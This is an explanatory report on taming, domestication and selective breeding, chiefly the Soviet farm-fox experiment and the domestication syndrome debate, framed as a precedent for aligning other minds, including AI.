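# Domestication and animal training as precedents for aligning other minds

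## Taming, domestication and training: the basic ideas

People have changed the behaviour of other species in two main ways. In domestication, a population lives with people for many generations and develops inherited differences from its wild relatives. In training, an individual animal learns during its lifetime what its actions lead to. The relationships that archaeologists recognise as domestic go back only about 20,000 years, roughly 3% of the time humans have existed, according to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025). Yet people, livestock and pets now make up 94% of the mass of all living mammals.

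Many domestic animals could kill the people who keep them. A dairy cow weighs several times as much as the farmer who milks her, horses kick, and large dogs sleep in houses with small children, yet on most days no one is hurt. In artificial intelligence research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. Some writers have pointed to dogs and farm animals as a sign that people have already done this with another kind of mind.

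A cow that is safe to live beside has not necessarily been aligned. An animal may be harmless because it is fenced in, because the farmer castrated it, because it was kept when its bad-tempered brothers were slaughtered, or because its species runs from people anyway. To tell these explanations apart, we first have to distinguish taming, domestication and training, which people often conflate in everyday speech.

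### An elephant, a sheep and a guide dog

Taming means getting one animal used to people during its own life, with no inherited change. The Asian elephants that haul timber in Myanmar are a fairly pure case. In the procedure described in *Investigating changes within the handling system of the largest semi-captive population* (Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues, 2019), a calf stays with its mother and sees little of people until weaning at four or five years. Then, over one month in the cold season, handlers called mahouts hold it in a breast-band, crowd round it, rub it and sing to it until it tolerates their touch and accepts a rider. Many experts think parts of the procedure are traumatic, so they would prefer a gradual introduction with rewards.

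Outside working hours, the elephants roam the forest and mate there, sometimes with wild bulls. *Birth seasonality and calf mortality in a large population of Asian elephants* reports no selective breeding, so each calf is no tamer at birth than its mother was. *Faecal Glucocorticoid Metabolites and H/L Ratio Are Related Markers of Stress* records that for decades about half of the working elephants came from the wild. Handlers tamed those too, so tameness seems to depend little on ancestry.

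A tamed animal may also respond only to particular people. Crawley and colleagues interviewed mahouts, 65% of whom called their elephant easy to handle and 8% difficult. But the mahouts reported that 44% of the elephants responded only to their own mahout, and just 21% responded to everyone. The typical mahout had been with his current elephant for twelve months.

Domestication gives animals an inherited tolerance of people. According to *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication* (Driscoll, Macdonald and O'Brien, 2009), people in south-eastern Anatolia and Iraq began to keep mouflon, the wild ancestors of sheep, for food about 12,000 years ago. A domestic lamb still has to get used to its shepherd, but it is born with a tolerance of people that a mouflon lamb lacks. It passes this tolerance on to its own offspring, so people don't have to domesticate each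 generation again.

An animal can be tame or domesticated without being both. Driscoll and colleagues cite the Spanish fighting bull, which is domesticated but not tame, and the hand-raised cheetah, which is tame but still wild. Breeding in captivity is not enough for domestication either. Tigers, gorillas and polar bears breed readily in zoos, but nobody considers them domesticated.

A guide dog is trained as well as domesticated and tamed. Its ancestors lived with people for many thousands of years, and it grew up among people as a puppy, but no dog is born knowing that it should stop at a kerb. Trainers teach this by operant conditioning, a form of learning in which consequences make a behaviour more or less frequent. They also teach the dog to refuse the command to go forward when a car is coming, so that it does what its owner needs rather than what its owner said. Its puppies inherit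 none of this training. When a guide dog behaves well, it is hard to tell how much is due to its trainer, the family that raised it and its ancestors.

### What counts as domestication

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder treats domestication as a relationship that lasts over many generations and benefits both sides. One organism takes on significant influence over the reproduction and care of another to get a more predictable supply of something it wants. The partner survives and reproduces more successfully than those of its kind outside the relationship, though this does not mean that it has a pleasant life.

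Many other definitions compete with hers. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected some fifty, the oldest from 1865, and found no consensus. They sorted the definitions by nine points on which they differ, including whether the change must be heritable, whether it must benefit people, whether people must have bred for it on purpose, and whether one side must control the other.

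Lord and colleagues want to define domestication without requiring human control or mutual benefit. Control fits the facts badly, since 76 to 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Mutual benefit is hard to prove, because farming gave people more food but also worse teeth and, most likely, measles from cattle. They define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that human activity creates, and they count a population as domestic if it can no longer sustain itself anywhere else. By this test the house sparrow and the body louse are domestic, but the horse is not, because herds of horses sustain themselves without people.

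A definition of domestication that includes lice can still help a discussion of alignment, because it shows that an animal can adapt to living with humans without doing what they want. Lice have adapted to people about as closely as any animal can, but they serve no human purpose.

The same dispute extends to the distinction between "artificial" and "natural" selection. Charles Darwin used the work of animal breeders to explain how selection operates in nature. He distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a standard, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like without intending to change the breed. Driscoll and colleagues call artificial selection "wholly unnatural" and regard it as the mechanism behind most domestic species. Lord and colleagues call the division a false dichotomy. They point to the chicken. Dry rice farming attracted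 its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, to live near people, who took more than 500 years to make chickens part of their diet.

The two camps disagree less than their wording suggests. Driscoll and colleagues themselves attribute the origin of the house cat to natural selection, since wildcats that could tolerate people moved into early farming settlements, and people let them stay. They also distinguish weak artificial selection, in which people cull some of a herd and let the rest mate freely, from strong artificial selection, in which people arrange the matings. A review summarised in Washington University in St. Louis' *The story of animal domestication retold* found that even for livestock, intentional breeding of large herbivores mattered less than scholars had thought. In *What is domestication?*, Purugganan (2022) objects that definitions based on human intention understate the role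 of unconscious selection and leave out other species that domesticate, such as insects.

If early sheep, cats and chickens grew tolerant of people mostly because tolerant animals did well near people, then people noticed a convenient result and kept it, rather than choosing a behaviour and producing it. That would make early domestication a weaker precedent for aligning other minds than the deliberate breeding of later centuries, which is a much better test of what people can do on purpose.

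Here, domestication means inherited change in a population that lives with people over many generations, with or without deliberate breeding. Horses are domesticated in this sense. Selective breeding is a narrower term that means choosing which animals reproduce based on traits people want.

### How selection changes a population

Selective breeding works only on differences that parents pass on. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to inherited differences. For predicting the result of breeding, geneticists count only gene effects that add together, because only those pass predictably from parent to offspring:

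h² = V_A / V_P

Here V_P is all the variation in the trait and V_A is the part that comes from these additive effects. The breeder's equation then gives the change from one generation to the next:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the selected parents' average and the average of the whole population. R, the response, is the difference between their offspring's average and that same population average.

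Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shepherd wants calmer sheep. She measures how close she can walk to each animal before it moves off, and the flock's average is 10 metres. She breeds only from rams and ewes that average 6 metres, so S is 4 metres. If heritability (h²) is 0.3, then R = 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 metres, and the next generation will average 8.8 metres. The other 2.8 metres of the parents' advantage are lost because they came from things that lambs do not inherit, such as gentle handling early in life or luck on the day of the measurement. If she selects the rams in the same way but breeds from every ewe, S falls to 2 metres and the gain to 0.6 metres. Five generations at the full rate would bring the average down to 4 metres if S and h² stayed the same, but they seldom do for long because selection reduces the variation it depends on.

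In the equation, h² can be understood as the slope of the line fitted to a plot of each pair of parents' average against the average of their grown offspring. A slope of 1 would mean that offspring match their parents' average exactly, and a slope of 0 would mean that the parents' average doesn't help predict the offspring's. If calm ewes teach their lambs to be calm as well as passing on their genes, the line gets steeper and tameness looks more heritable than it is.

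Heritability (h²) describes a population in a particular environment, so a value of 0.3 does not mean that genes cause 30% of one sheep's nervousness. If half the flock went to a rough handler and half to a gentle one, the sheep's nervousness would vary more for non-genetic reasons, and h² would fall even though no genes had changed.

The prediction also covers only what the shepherd measured, which was how sheep react to her, in her field, by day. Other traits can move at the same time. *Domestication affects the structure, development and stability of biobehavioural profiles* lists several forces that act on captive animals besides the breeder's choices, among them inbreeding, natural selection in captivity itself and the easing of old pressures such as predators. Three genetic terms are needed for the rest:

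- Genetic drift is chance change in gene frequencies, which is largest in small populations.
- Pleiotropy is the influence of one gene on several traits.
- Linkage is the tendency of genes that lie close together on a chromosome to pass to offspring together.

Pleiotropy and linkage both produce correlated responses, which are changes in one trait caused by selection on another. Linkage weakens over the generations as chromosomes swap segments, but in pleiotropy a single gene affects both traits, so a breeder cannot get one of its effects without the other. Drift takes a different course in each herd, so an odd trait in one small herd is very weak evidence about selection. Much of the argument over the Soviet farm foxes, which researchers bred for tameness, is about which of these causes explain the changes in the foxes.

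### Tests of reliable alignment

In this report, reliable alignment means behaviour that serves people's intentions, even in new situations, without supervision, and when the agent could gain by behaving differently. The report uses five questions to apply this definition to animals such as foxes, dogs and elephants. These questions are the report's own, not an agreed standard among biologists or animal trainers.

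1. Does the behaviour hold in new situations?
2. Does it hold when nobody is watching?
3. Does it last after the selection or the reward stops?
4. Does it hold when the animal could gain by breaking it?
5. What else changed along the way?

A new handler can be enough to make a situation new. Some timber elephants respond to only one mahout. They are tame by any ordinary standard, but their obedience would not carry over to a new handler if he left the job. Whether an animal behaves well without supervision is a separate question. Even in its own kitchen, a dog may leave a roast alone while its owner is in the room and eat it once the owner leaves.

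To answer the third question for a trained animal, the trainer stops the rewards and waits days or weeks. For a bred population, the wait is generations, and the breeder's equation helps predict the result. If people stop choosing which animals breed, S falls to zero and so does R, so the population stays as it is. It can return towards wildness only through drift or through natural selection in the other direction, for instance in a place where wary animals live longer.

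Temptation is the hardest of the five to study because good keepers routinely remove it. They build fences, feed the dog before guests arrive and keep the bull away from the footpath. That is sensible husbandry, but an animal that has never had the chance to gain by misbehaving provides no evidence of whether it would. The last question is about harm. A breed can pass every other test and still be less healthy as a result, and some of the harm may fall on the animal alone.

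All of this concerns behaviour, so a sheep can pass without sharing any of the shepherd's aims. It is debatable whether that should count as alignment or only as a convenient arrangement. The questions also have no natural pass mark, because how much failure people can tolerate depends on what the animal can do. A shepherd loses a morning when a ewe bolts, but a bull elephant that turns on his mahout may kill him.

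## The Soviet farm-fox experiment and its reinterpretation

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark-coated form of the red fox, for tameness towards people. Unlike the first farmers, he picked the behaviour in advance, set a rule for choosing parents and compared the result with foxes that nobody had selected for it. His experiment, which his colleague Lyudmila Trut ran for decades, is therefore one of the clearest cases of people setting out to breed friendliness into another species.

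Belyaev also wanted to explain why different species of domestic mammal share features such as white patches, floppy ears and curly tails, a pattern that Darwin had noticed and biologists now call the domestication syndrome. He suspected that selection for tameness had produced all of these features. He reasoned that genes that regulate behaviour also regulate hormones and early growth. He therefore predicted that breeding for tameness would change the animal's body as well, a correlated response caused by pleiotropy.

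### Choosing the parents

Most of Belyaev's first 130 foxes, 100 females and 30 males, came from an Estonian fur farm (Trut, *Early Canid Domestication*, 1999). An experimenter put a gloved hand into the cage and watched the fox's reaction. According to the review *Human Social Evolution*, most of the founders reacted with fear, aggression or both, while a few were calmer and explored the glove.

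Trut describes a longer series of tests that begins when a pup is one month old. An experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke and hold it. Each pup goes through this twice, once in a cage and once loose in an enclosure, where it can approach either the person or another pup. The team repeats the test every month until the pup is six or seven months old. When the fox reaches sexual maturity, at seven or eight months, it gets a class:

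- Class III foxes flee from people, or bite when someone strokes or handles them.
- Class II foxes let people pet and handle them but show no friendliness in return.
- Class I foxes wag their tails and whine at people.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimper for attention and sniff and lick the experimenters as dogs do.

By the late 1990s the team typically bred no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. It also brings in foxes from commercial farms to limit inbreeding. The team does not train the foxes, which spend most of their lives in cages and meet people only for short, timed periods. This makes it easier to attribute differences in tameness to ancestry rather than handling.

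The institute in Novosibirsk has two other lines of foxes for comparison. One is farm foxes that nobody selects for behaviour. *Fear and Foxes* (Simpson, 2020) describes the other, in which researchers breed the most aggressive animals with each other. Researchers also swapped newborn pups between tame and aggressive mothers, and the pups grew up to behave like their genetic parents rather than their foster mothers. Trut's group transplanted embryos between mothers of different temperaments to control for influences in the womb. They concluded that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how foxes defend themselves against an experimenter.

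If heritability is 0.35, the breeder's equation predicts rapid change. Suppose that tameness scores follow a bell curve and that the team breeds from the top 5% of males and the top 20% of females. The parents' average then lies about 1.73 standard deviations above the herd's. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one of the average.) The response is

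R = 0.35 × 1.73 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

After five generations at that rate, the average fox would be tamer than all but about one in 700 of the founders. The real gain was probably smaller, because variation shrinks under selection and the 35% may include non-additive effects. But with selection this strict, it is not surprising that the foxes changed within a few years.

### Friendlier foxes with lower stress hormones

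The team added the elite class in the sixth generation, when some foxes had become friendlier than the Class I description. By the tenth generation 18% of pups were elite, and by the twentieth 35%. Trut reported in 1999 that the share had reached 70 to 80%, after 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes. Even the Class III foxes in this population would eat from a person's hand and were tamer than the calmest foxes on ordinary farms.

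The selected pups respond to sounds two days earlier than other farm foxes and open their eyes a day earlier, but they first show fear of unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later instead of at six. This gives them at least three more weeks to get used to people. Part of what they inherit is therefore a longer period in which they can be tamed, though they still need some contact with people during that time.

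The selected foxes' stress hormones also fell. After 12 generations, their resting blood level of corticosteroids, the adrenal hormones (including cortisol) that help an animal cope with stress, was slightly more than half that of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. The adrenal glands also reacted less sharply to emotional stress. Trut gives no sample sizes for these results, so the size of the drop is hard to judge. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports a similar halving by generation 15 but compares the selected foxes with "wild foxes", although if these are Trut's control animals, they were farm foxes.

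Simpson reports that tame foxes also have less ACTH in their blood than aggressive ones. ACTH is the pituitary hormone that makes the adrenal glands release corticosteroids, so the two findings are consistent. However, comparing tame with aggressive foxes cannot show which line changed, because breeders bred them in opposite directions. Low stress hormones may also be a result of tameness rather than its cause, since a caged fox that isn't afraid of people has less reason to be stressed when they walk past all day.

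These results are good evidence that people can breed animals for a chosen response to humans, but much weaker evidence of reliable alignment. The tests took place on a farm, with an experimenter present and often holding food. Trut mentions several foxes that escaped for days and all came back, and a few that researchers raised at home, which she found as devoted as dogs and as independent as cats. These anecdotes are encouraging about how the foxes behave in new situations, but an escaped farm fox may also return because it is hungry. Friendliness towards people also didn't make the foxes gentle in general. In group tests, pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention.

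### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

The experiment began with fur-farm foxes, though popular accounts often describe them as wild. Dugatkin writes of "what amounted to a population of wild foxes", and Trut's magazine article is titled *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut had written in 1999 that the founders were already tamer than their wild relatives, because farmers had bred foxes since the start of the twentieth century. Belyaev also correctly described them as fur-farm foxes, but confusingly called his unselected foxes "wild controls". In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues traced the farm foxes back to eastern Canada and argued that this history changes what the experiment can prove.

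In the 19th century, fur traders tried repeatedly to farm foxes and failed. Most captive foxes would not breed, and vixens often ate their young. On Prince Edward Island, Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton gave their animals large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. They had a breeding pair by 1883 and started a farm with two pairs four years later. Dalton bred for jet-black fur and Oulton for white bars on the outer hairs. Lord and colleagues found no record of deliberate breeding for friendliness, though experts of the time believed that docile foxes had more young. The review *Being a Dog* states that the Canadian stock was selected for docility over more than 50 generations, which seems to go beyond the records.

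In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur industry, supplied 65 pairs from the island to start fox farming in Russia. A 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his foxes.

Genetic evidence also supports the foxes' Canadian origin. Lord and colleagues cite tests of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, in 24 foxes from the experiment. All 24 carried Canadian types, mostly from the east. The sample is small, and mitochondrial DNA cannot trace the fathers' side. A larger study, *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024), found 15 maternal types in 369 foxes from ten farm populations. All 15 types were native to North America. Most were consistent with eastern Canadian ancestry, and a few pointed to Alaska or the west. Trut co-authored that study, so the two sides no longer disagree about the Canadian origin.

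This history helps explain why the experiment worked so quickly. Belyaev's foxes already varied in friendliness, and he chose especially calm ones as founders, so he only had to make existing gene variants more common rather than wait for new mutations. Lord and colleagues compare this with a study of dogs in which breeders started with nervous animals and saw a change within three generations. Belyaev's rats, which came from a population living close to people, took 13 generations, while the wild river otters he tried mostly failed to breed. Ten generations is therefore a fair estimate for farm foxes under strict selection, but a poor guide to how long a wild species would take.

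Lord and colleagues also suggest that any domestication of the foxes' behaviour was arguably complete on Prince Edward Island. That seems too strong, because most of Belyaev's founders still reacted to a hand with fear or aggression. Fur farmers still have this problem. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) lists a fearful temperament among the causes of stress when people handle farmed foxes. Selection in Novosibirsk produced foxes that whimper for human company, which more than a century of breeding for fur did not do.

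### Did tameness change the foxes' bodies?

Trut reported that new physical traits began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations. Patches of white fur came first, then floppy ears and rolled tails. After 15 to 20 generations she also saw foxes with shorter legs and tails and with misaligned jaws. Most of these traits stayed rare, appearing in between a few foxes per hundred and a few per ten thousand, but she reported that they were at least ten times rarer on commercial farms.

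Lord and colleagues set three criteria that a trait must meet before anyone can call it a by-product of selection for tameness:

1. Onset: the trait appears, or quickly becomes more common, when selection for tameness begins.
2. Frequency: it is significantly more common in the selected population than in the unselected one.
3. Association: within the selected population, tamer individuals are more likely to have it.

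The third criterion best distinguishes Belyaev's explanation from chance. If the same genes make a fox both tame and white-patched, the tamest foxes in the population should have more white patches than their less tame relatives. There would be no reason to expect this if the patches had spread by accident.

The figures that Lord and colleagues collected on the foxes are as follows.

| Trait | First recorded | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
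|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | Prince Edward Island | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | First described in the selected foxes; earlier history unknown | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | Prince Edward Island | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | Prince Edward Island | 0.23% | 0.17% |
| Longer breeding season | Prince Edward Island | 16% | No figure given |
| Earlier sexual maturity | Novosibirsk | About one month earlier | Baseline |

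The famous floppy ears are almost as rare in the tame foxes as in the others. White patches and curled tails differ a good deal in frequency between the two groups, although the published figures come without significance tests. But the island's farmers had bred for white markings decades before Belyaev began his experiment. They had noticed that two white-marked parents sometimes produced pups that held their heads askew. Belyaev later described the same defect in his own foxes, so the same gene may well be involved. For the third criterion, Lord and colleagues found no data on any of the traits in the table.

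They then examined seven other well-studied mammals (dogs, cats, goats, pigs, rabbits, rats and mice) and found none in which the syndrome traits met all three criteria. Often the evidence came only from modern breeds and so doesn't show what happened at the start of domestication. In dogs and cats, white spotting and varied coat colours were clearly more common in animals outside the modern breeds than in the wild population, but the skulls of domestic cats were indistinguishable from those of African wildcats. Writers on the syndrome also disagree about which traits it includes. Across ten publications that defined it, no trait appeared in every list.

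Some of the foxes' traits may be fairly direct effects of reduced fear. Foxes raise their tails when they are excited, so a curled tail may reflect a fox's mood when a person approaches. Chronic stress suppresses breeding in captivity, so lower stress could explain the longer breeding season. An early report from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year, and that a fox that grew more fearful with age stopped breeding early. This links tameness to a bodily trait within individuals, but the reversal suggests that the link works through stress rather than a gene that permanently alters the body.

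Genetic drift could account for other differences. The farm population began with very few animals, and it lost more variation when farmers shipped foxes to Russia and again when Belyaev chose his 130. A population with 30 breeding males and 100 breeding females loses variation to drift about as fast as one with 46 of each, by the standard formula for unequal numbers of males and females. Later, when only 4 or 5% of males bred, a few tame fathers who happened to have white patches could have spread them widely.

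Lord and colleagues also suggest that the scoring may have been biased. Belyaev was looking for Darwin's traits, and his team could see which foxes had them. A researcher who expected a white-faced fox to be tame might have scored it slightly higher without realising it. Selecting for high scores would then have made white patches more common even if they had no genetic link to tameness.

### The replies

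Trut had answered two of the rival explanations, inbreeding and drift, in 1999. She rejected inbreeding because the team chose matings to avoid it, which kept the chance that a pup inherited both copies of a gene from the same ancestor at 2 to 7%. Some of the new traits also came from dominant genes, whose effects would already have been visible in the founders. These points are good evidence against the claim that inbreeding exposed hidden recessive genes, but weaker evidence against drift, because a dominant gene can become more common by chance without mating between relatives.

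Her other argument was that dogs, pigs, cattle and foxes had all changed in similar ways. If strict selection merely upset the foxes' genetic balance, each population should produce different oddities, depending on the mutations it happened to carry. She wrote that, on this view, if Belyaev had started with 130 foxes from North America, their descendants would have ended up with completely different novelties. Belyaev's foxes did in fact come from North America, and several of their novelties had existed there before his experiment. Her argument therefore rests on the comparison with other species, for which Lord and colleagues found the evidence patchy.

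Two letters disputed Lord and colleagues' argument, one by Trut and colleagues and the other by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, titled *Straw Foxes: Domestication Syndrome Evaluation Comes Up Short* (2020). Zeder agreed, in comments published by ScienceAlert, that the experiment had "really been oversold", mainly in popular accounts that made it grander and simpler than Belyaev and his successors intended. But she thought the case against it relied too heavily on missing studies. Her complaint is reasonable, because if nobody has checked whether the tamer foxes in a herd have more white fur, the association is unknown rather than disproved. Lord and colleagues put the burden of proof on the syndrome's proponents, calling it "An Attractive Hypothesis in Need of Evidence" in the subtitle of *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020).

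The geneticist Anna Kukekova, who studies the Novosibirsk foxes, told ScienceAlert that Belyaev knew his founders carried white spotting and never claimed it was linked to tameness. Her account is hard to reconcile with Trut's 1999 article, which states that Belyaev's hypothesis predicted more foxes with a white-patch mutation called Star as selection for tameness continued.

A third comment, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), takes a position in between. It calls the three criteria too strict, because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share, and defends a syndrome with a few core traits. But it accepts that there is little evidence that the cause is pleiotropy, which was central to Belyaev's idea. Biologists have since proposed other mechanisms, including changes in embryonic neural crest cells and disrupted reproduction.

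To test whether genetic drift made white patches common, researchers could breed several separate tame lines and several unselected lines from the same founders. If the patches became common in nearly all the tame lines but few of the unselected ones, chance would be a poor explanation. Counting more foxes from the same herd would not settle the question, because they all share the same history of chance changes in gene frequency.

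### Skulls of wild, farmed and tame foxes

Skull shape offers a more direct test, since museums still hold skulls of wild foxes from the region where fox farming began. Trut reported in 1999 that tame foxes tended to have shorter, wider snouts than other farm foxes. The underlying study found differences of only about 1 or 2% on a few measurements, and it did not correct for the effect of body size on shape.

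Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, measured 73 adult skulls: 30 from the tame line, 23 from the unselected line and 20 from wild foxes, nearly all of them trapped in eastern Canada between 1894 and 1952. They recorded the positions of 29 points on each skull, removed differences in size and orientation, and calculated the distances between the groups' average shapes. The distance was 0.0145 between the tame and unselected lines, 0.0351 between the unselected line and the wild foxes, and 0.0391 between the tame line and the wild foxes.

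After correction for size, wild foxes had snouts about 2% longer than either farmed group, and braincases about 7% wider and 7% larger in volume. Kistner and colleagues could not distinguish the tame line from the unselected one on these individual measurements. So most of the change in skull shape seems to have happened before Belyaev's selection, or for reasons that affected both lines equally.

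The samples were small, and nobody knows how the Russian institute picked the skulls it sent, so small effects of tameness could have gone unnoticed. Kistner and colleagues also cannot exclude the possibility that fur farmers had unintentionally favoured docile foxes, in which case some of the earlier change might still be due to tameness. But other effects of captivity could also explain that change, as could the farm population's descent from only a handful of pairs. The skulls are still evidence against the claim that very strong selection for tameness reliably reshapes the face, because such selection made the Novosibirsk foxes far friendlier but left their skulls almost unchanged.

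### The foxes since the 1990s

The behavioural result has held up well in this dispute. Strict selection made farm foxes much friendlier within about ten generations, and pups inherited the difference even when aggressive mothers raised them. Lord and colleagues accept this and call the experiment a powerful study of behavioural genetics, but they reject its use as proof that tameness alone produces white patches, floppy ears and short faces. The side effects of breeding for a behaviour therefore remain uncertain, because the foxes' bodies may have changed as a result of the selection or of their particular ancestry.

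Nobody has yet reported what happens to the tame line's behaviour once people stop selecting which foxes breed, though the experiment nearly ended for lack of money. The breeding herd numbered 700 in 1996, but two years later Trut's team had to cut it to 100 because they could not pay for food or salaries. They sold some foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders, who were under pressure to find animals that suffer less in captivity, and planned to sell pups as pets.

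The line survived, and Trut counted 58 generations of selection by early 2017. Dugatkin reported in 2018 that the experiments were continuing. The colony is not unusually inbred by the standards of fox farms, although a cut from 700 animals to 100 strengthens genetic drift. In a University of Illinois release on the 2024 study of farm-fox DNA, one of the researchers described the Novosibirsk populations as among the most genetically diverse in captivity and credited the institute's careful pedigree records and mating plans.

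## The domestication syndrome and the neural crest hypothesis

Belyaev's idea that breeding for tameness also changes the body needs a mechanism, because it is not obvious why a calm fox should have white paws. Darwin faced the same puzzle in 1868, when he described features that many domestic mammals share and their wild relatives lack. *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals* (Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch, 2014) reviews the two explanations he considered. One was that gentler living conditions and better food produce the features, but domestic animals that returned to the wild have kept one of them, small brains, for as many as 40 generations. The other was that the features come from crossing different breeds or species, but experimenters who bred tame animals from a single stock report many of the same features.

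The mechanism matters to anyone breeding animals for behaviour. If the same gene variants reduce fear and whiten the coat, a breeder who selects for tameness will also get whiter coats. If the bodily changes come from the way captive animals live and mate, a breeder might avoid many of them by changing those conditions.

### From tameness to white patches

Neural crest cells first appear along the back of the early embryo, at the edge of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. They then migrate through the body and form pigment cells, much of the face and jaws, parts of the teeth, the nerve clusters of the fight-or-flight system, and the adrenal medulla, the inner part of the adrenal gland, which releases adrenaline. According to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, Wilkins and Wrangham compared the traits of the domestication syndrome with the tissues these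 cells affect, and within half an hour decided that the neural crest could plausibly explain most of the traits.

The hypothesis they published with Fitch is a causal chain:

1. People, or life close to people, favour animals that react with less fear and aggression.
2. Some animals are calmer because they carry gene variants that slightly weaken neural crest development.
3. With fewer of these cells, the adrenal glands are smaller and the fear response is weaker and matures later.
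4. The same shortage leaves fewer cells for pigment, ear cartilage, jaws and teeth, so these change too, although nobody selected them.

The shortage could arise because too few cells form, too few finish migrating, or they divide too little after they arrive. Wilkins and colleagues mainly suspect migration, because white patches often appear far from where the cells start, on the paws, the tip of the tail and the middle of the belly. They expect dozens of genes to contribute, each with a small effect, since strong mutations in neural crest genes often kill the embryo. If wild populations already carry these small-effect variants, selection can act on them quickly.

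Human genetic disorders show that neural crest defects can affect several parts of the body at once. People with Waardenburg syndrome may be deaf and have a white forelock. Treacher Collins syndrome causes small jaws and malformed ears, and about 60% of patients have missing or deformed teeth. People with Mowat-Wilson syndrome have a narrow jaw, unusual ears and a cheerful manner that Wilkins and colleagues compare with tameness. But they also have intellectual disability and epilepsy, so their cheerfulness is weak evidence that a mild neural crest deficit would make a healthy animal tame.

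### Direct and indirect effects

The hypothesis attributes some traits to tissues that neural crest cells form and others to tissues that they only influence. The species counts below come from the 2014 paper.

| Trait | Domestic species listed | Proposed link to the neural crest |
|---|---|---|
| Tameness | All | Direct, through the adrenal medulla and fight-or-flight nerves |
| White or brown patches | 18 | Direct, through pigment cells |
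| Floppy ears | 8 | Direct, through ear cartilage |
| Shorter muzzle | 8 | Direct, through the bones of the face |
| Smaller teeth | 3 | Direct, through tooth-forming cells |
| Smaller brain | 17 | Indirect, through a growth signal to the forebrain |
| More frequent breeding cycles | 8 | Indirect, through hormonal control of the ovaries |
| Curly tail | 3 | None yet |

Some of these entries are doubtful. For example, the list includes cats among the species with shorter muzzles, but Lord and colleagues found that domestic cats' skulls were indistinguishable from those of African wildcats.

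The link to tameness is also less direct than it seems. The foxes' corticosteroid levels fell, but these hormones are made in the adrenal cortex, the outer part of the gland, which does not develop from neural crest cells. Wilkins and colleagues reply that these cells still influence how the cortex grows. That is possible, but the best-known hormonal evidence from the foxes still provides little information about the medulla, where the hypothesis has its clearest link to fear.

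They also propose that a slower-maturing stress system explains why tame fox pups have longer to get used to people. They put this period at about six weeks in unselected foxes and three to four months in tame ones, a larger difference than Trut reported in 1999.

The explanation for smaller brains is based on experiments with chick embryos. When researchers removed neural crest cells from the head region, a growth signal disappeared and many forebrain cells died, so a milder shortage of these cells might shrink the forebrain. But the tame foxes' brains are only about 2% smaller than those of their untamed predecessors, and laboratory mice show no reduction, so animals can become very tame without a much smaller brain.

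Wilkins and colleagues also describe tests that could count against their hypothesis. Researchers could label neural crest cells from domestic chickens and transplant them into embryos of the wild junglefowl. If the cells developed and functioned normally there, and in similar tests on other species, the hypothesis would be false. If the hypothesis is correct, mice or rats from non-domestic stock, engineered to have mildly reduced neural crest migration, should develop several of the syndrome's traits. At least some of the genes associated with tameness in foxes and rats should also affect the neural crest.

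### Three objections and a reply

Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, object that many of these traits are not general features of domestic animals. They accept a small core of changes in behaviour, body, brain and colour. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, think the data are too limited to conclude that a syndrome exists. The core changes also vary between species. Brains have shrunk by only 7% in domestic pigeons but by 35% in domestic turkeys, and studies of skulls in wild and domestic mammals found no single pattern of change. Some differences, such as the floppy ears of certain dog breeds, may date from recent breeding.

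Wilkins and colleagues expected domesticated populations to differ in which traits they show, because each carries different gene variants. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test on anatomy alone. If floppy ears count as support for the hypothesis but their absence doesn't count against it, surveys of ears can't refute it.

The second objection is that traits that occur together need not share a genetic cause. Many neural crest genes have several functions, but the hypothesis requires individual gene variants that each alter several domestic traits (pleiotropy). In one set of chicken crosses, different traits at first seemed to depend on the same stretches of chromosome. After more generations of interbreeding had shuffled the chromosomes further, the traits turned out to depend on separate genes that lay close together (linkage). The study concerned a sexual ornament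 and bone, so it does not rule out pleiotropy between tameness and coat colour, but it shows how easily researchers can mistake linkage for pleiotropy.

Johnsson and colleagues, who call the hypothesis "an explanation looking for a problem", also argue that even if a single mechanism existed, the evidence that it involves the neural crest would be weak. Most of that evidence comes from scans for selective sweeps, stretches of DNA where a favoured variant has spread quickly. Several scans found genes with a role in the neural crest, but these genes have many other roles, including in brain development, and the scans contain no information about the animals' traits. In a comparison of dogs and wolves, the apparent link rested on three related categories of gene function among hundreds, plus a handful of individual genes. They compare this to calling anything French "Paris-associated", which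 is true but uninformative. Sweeps may also be too recent to be evidence about early domestication, as two strong ones in chickens are.

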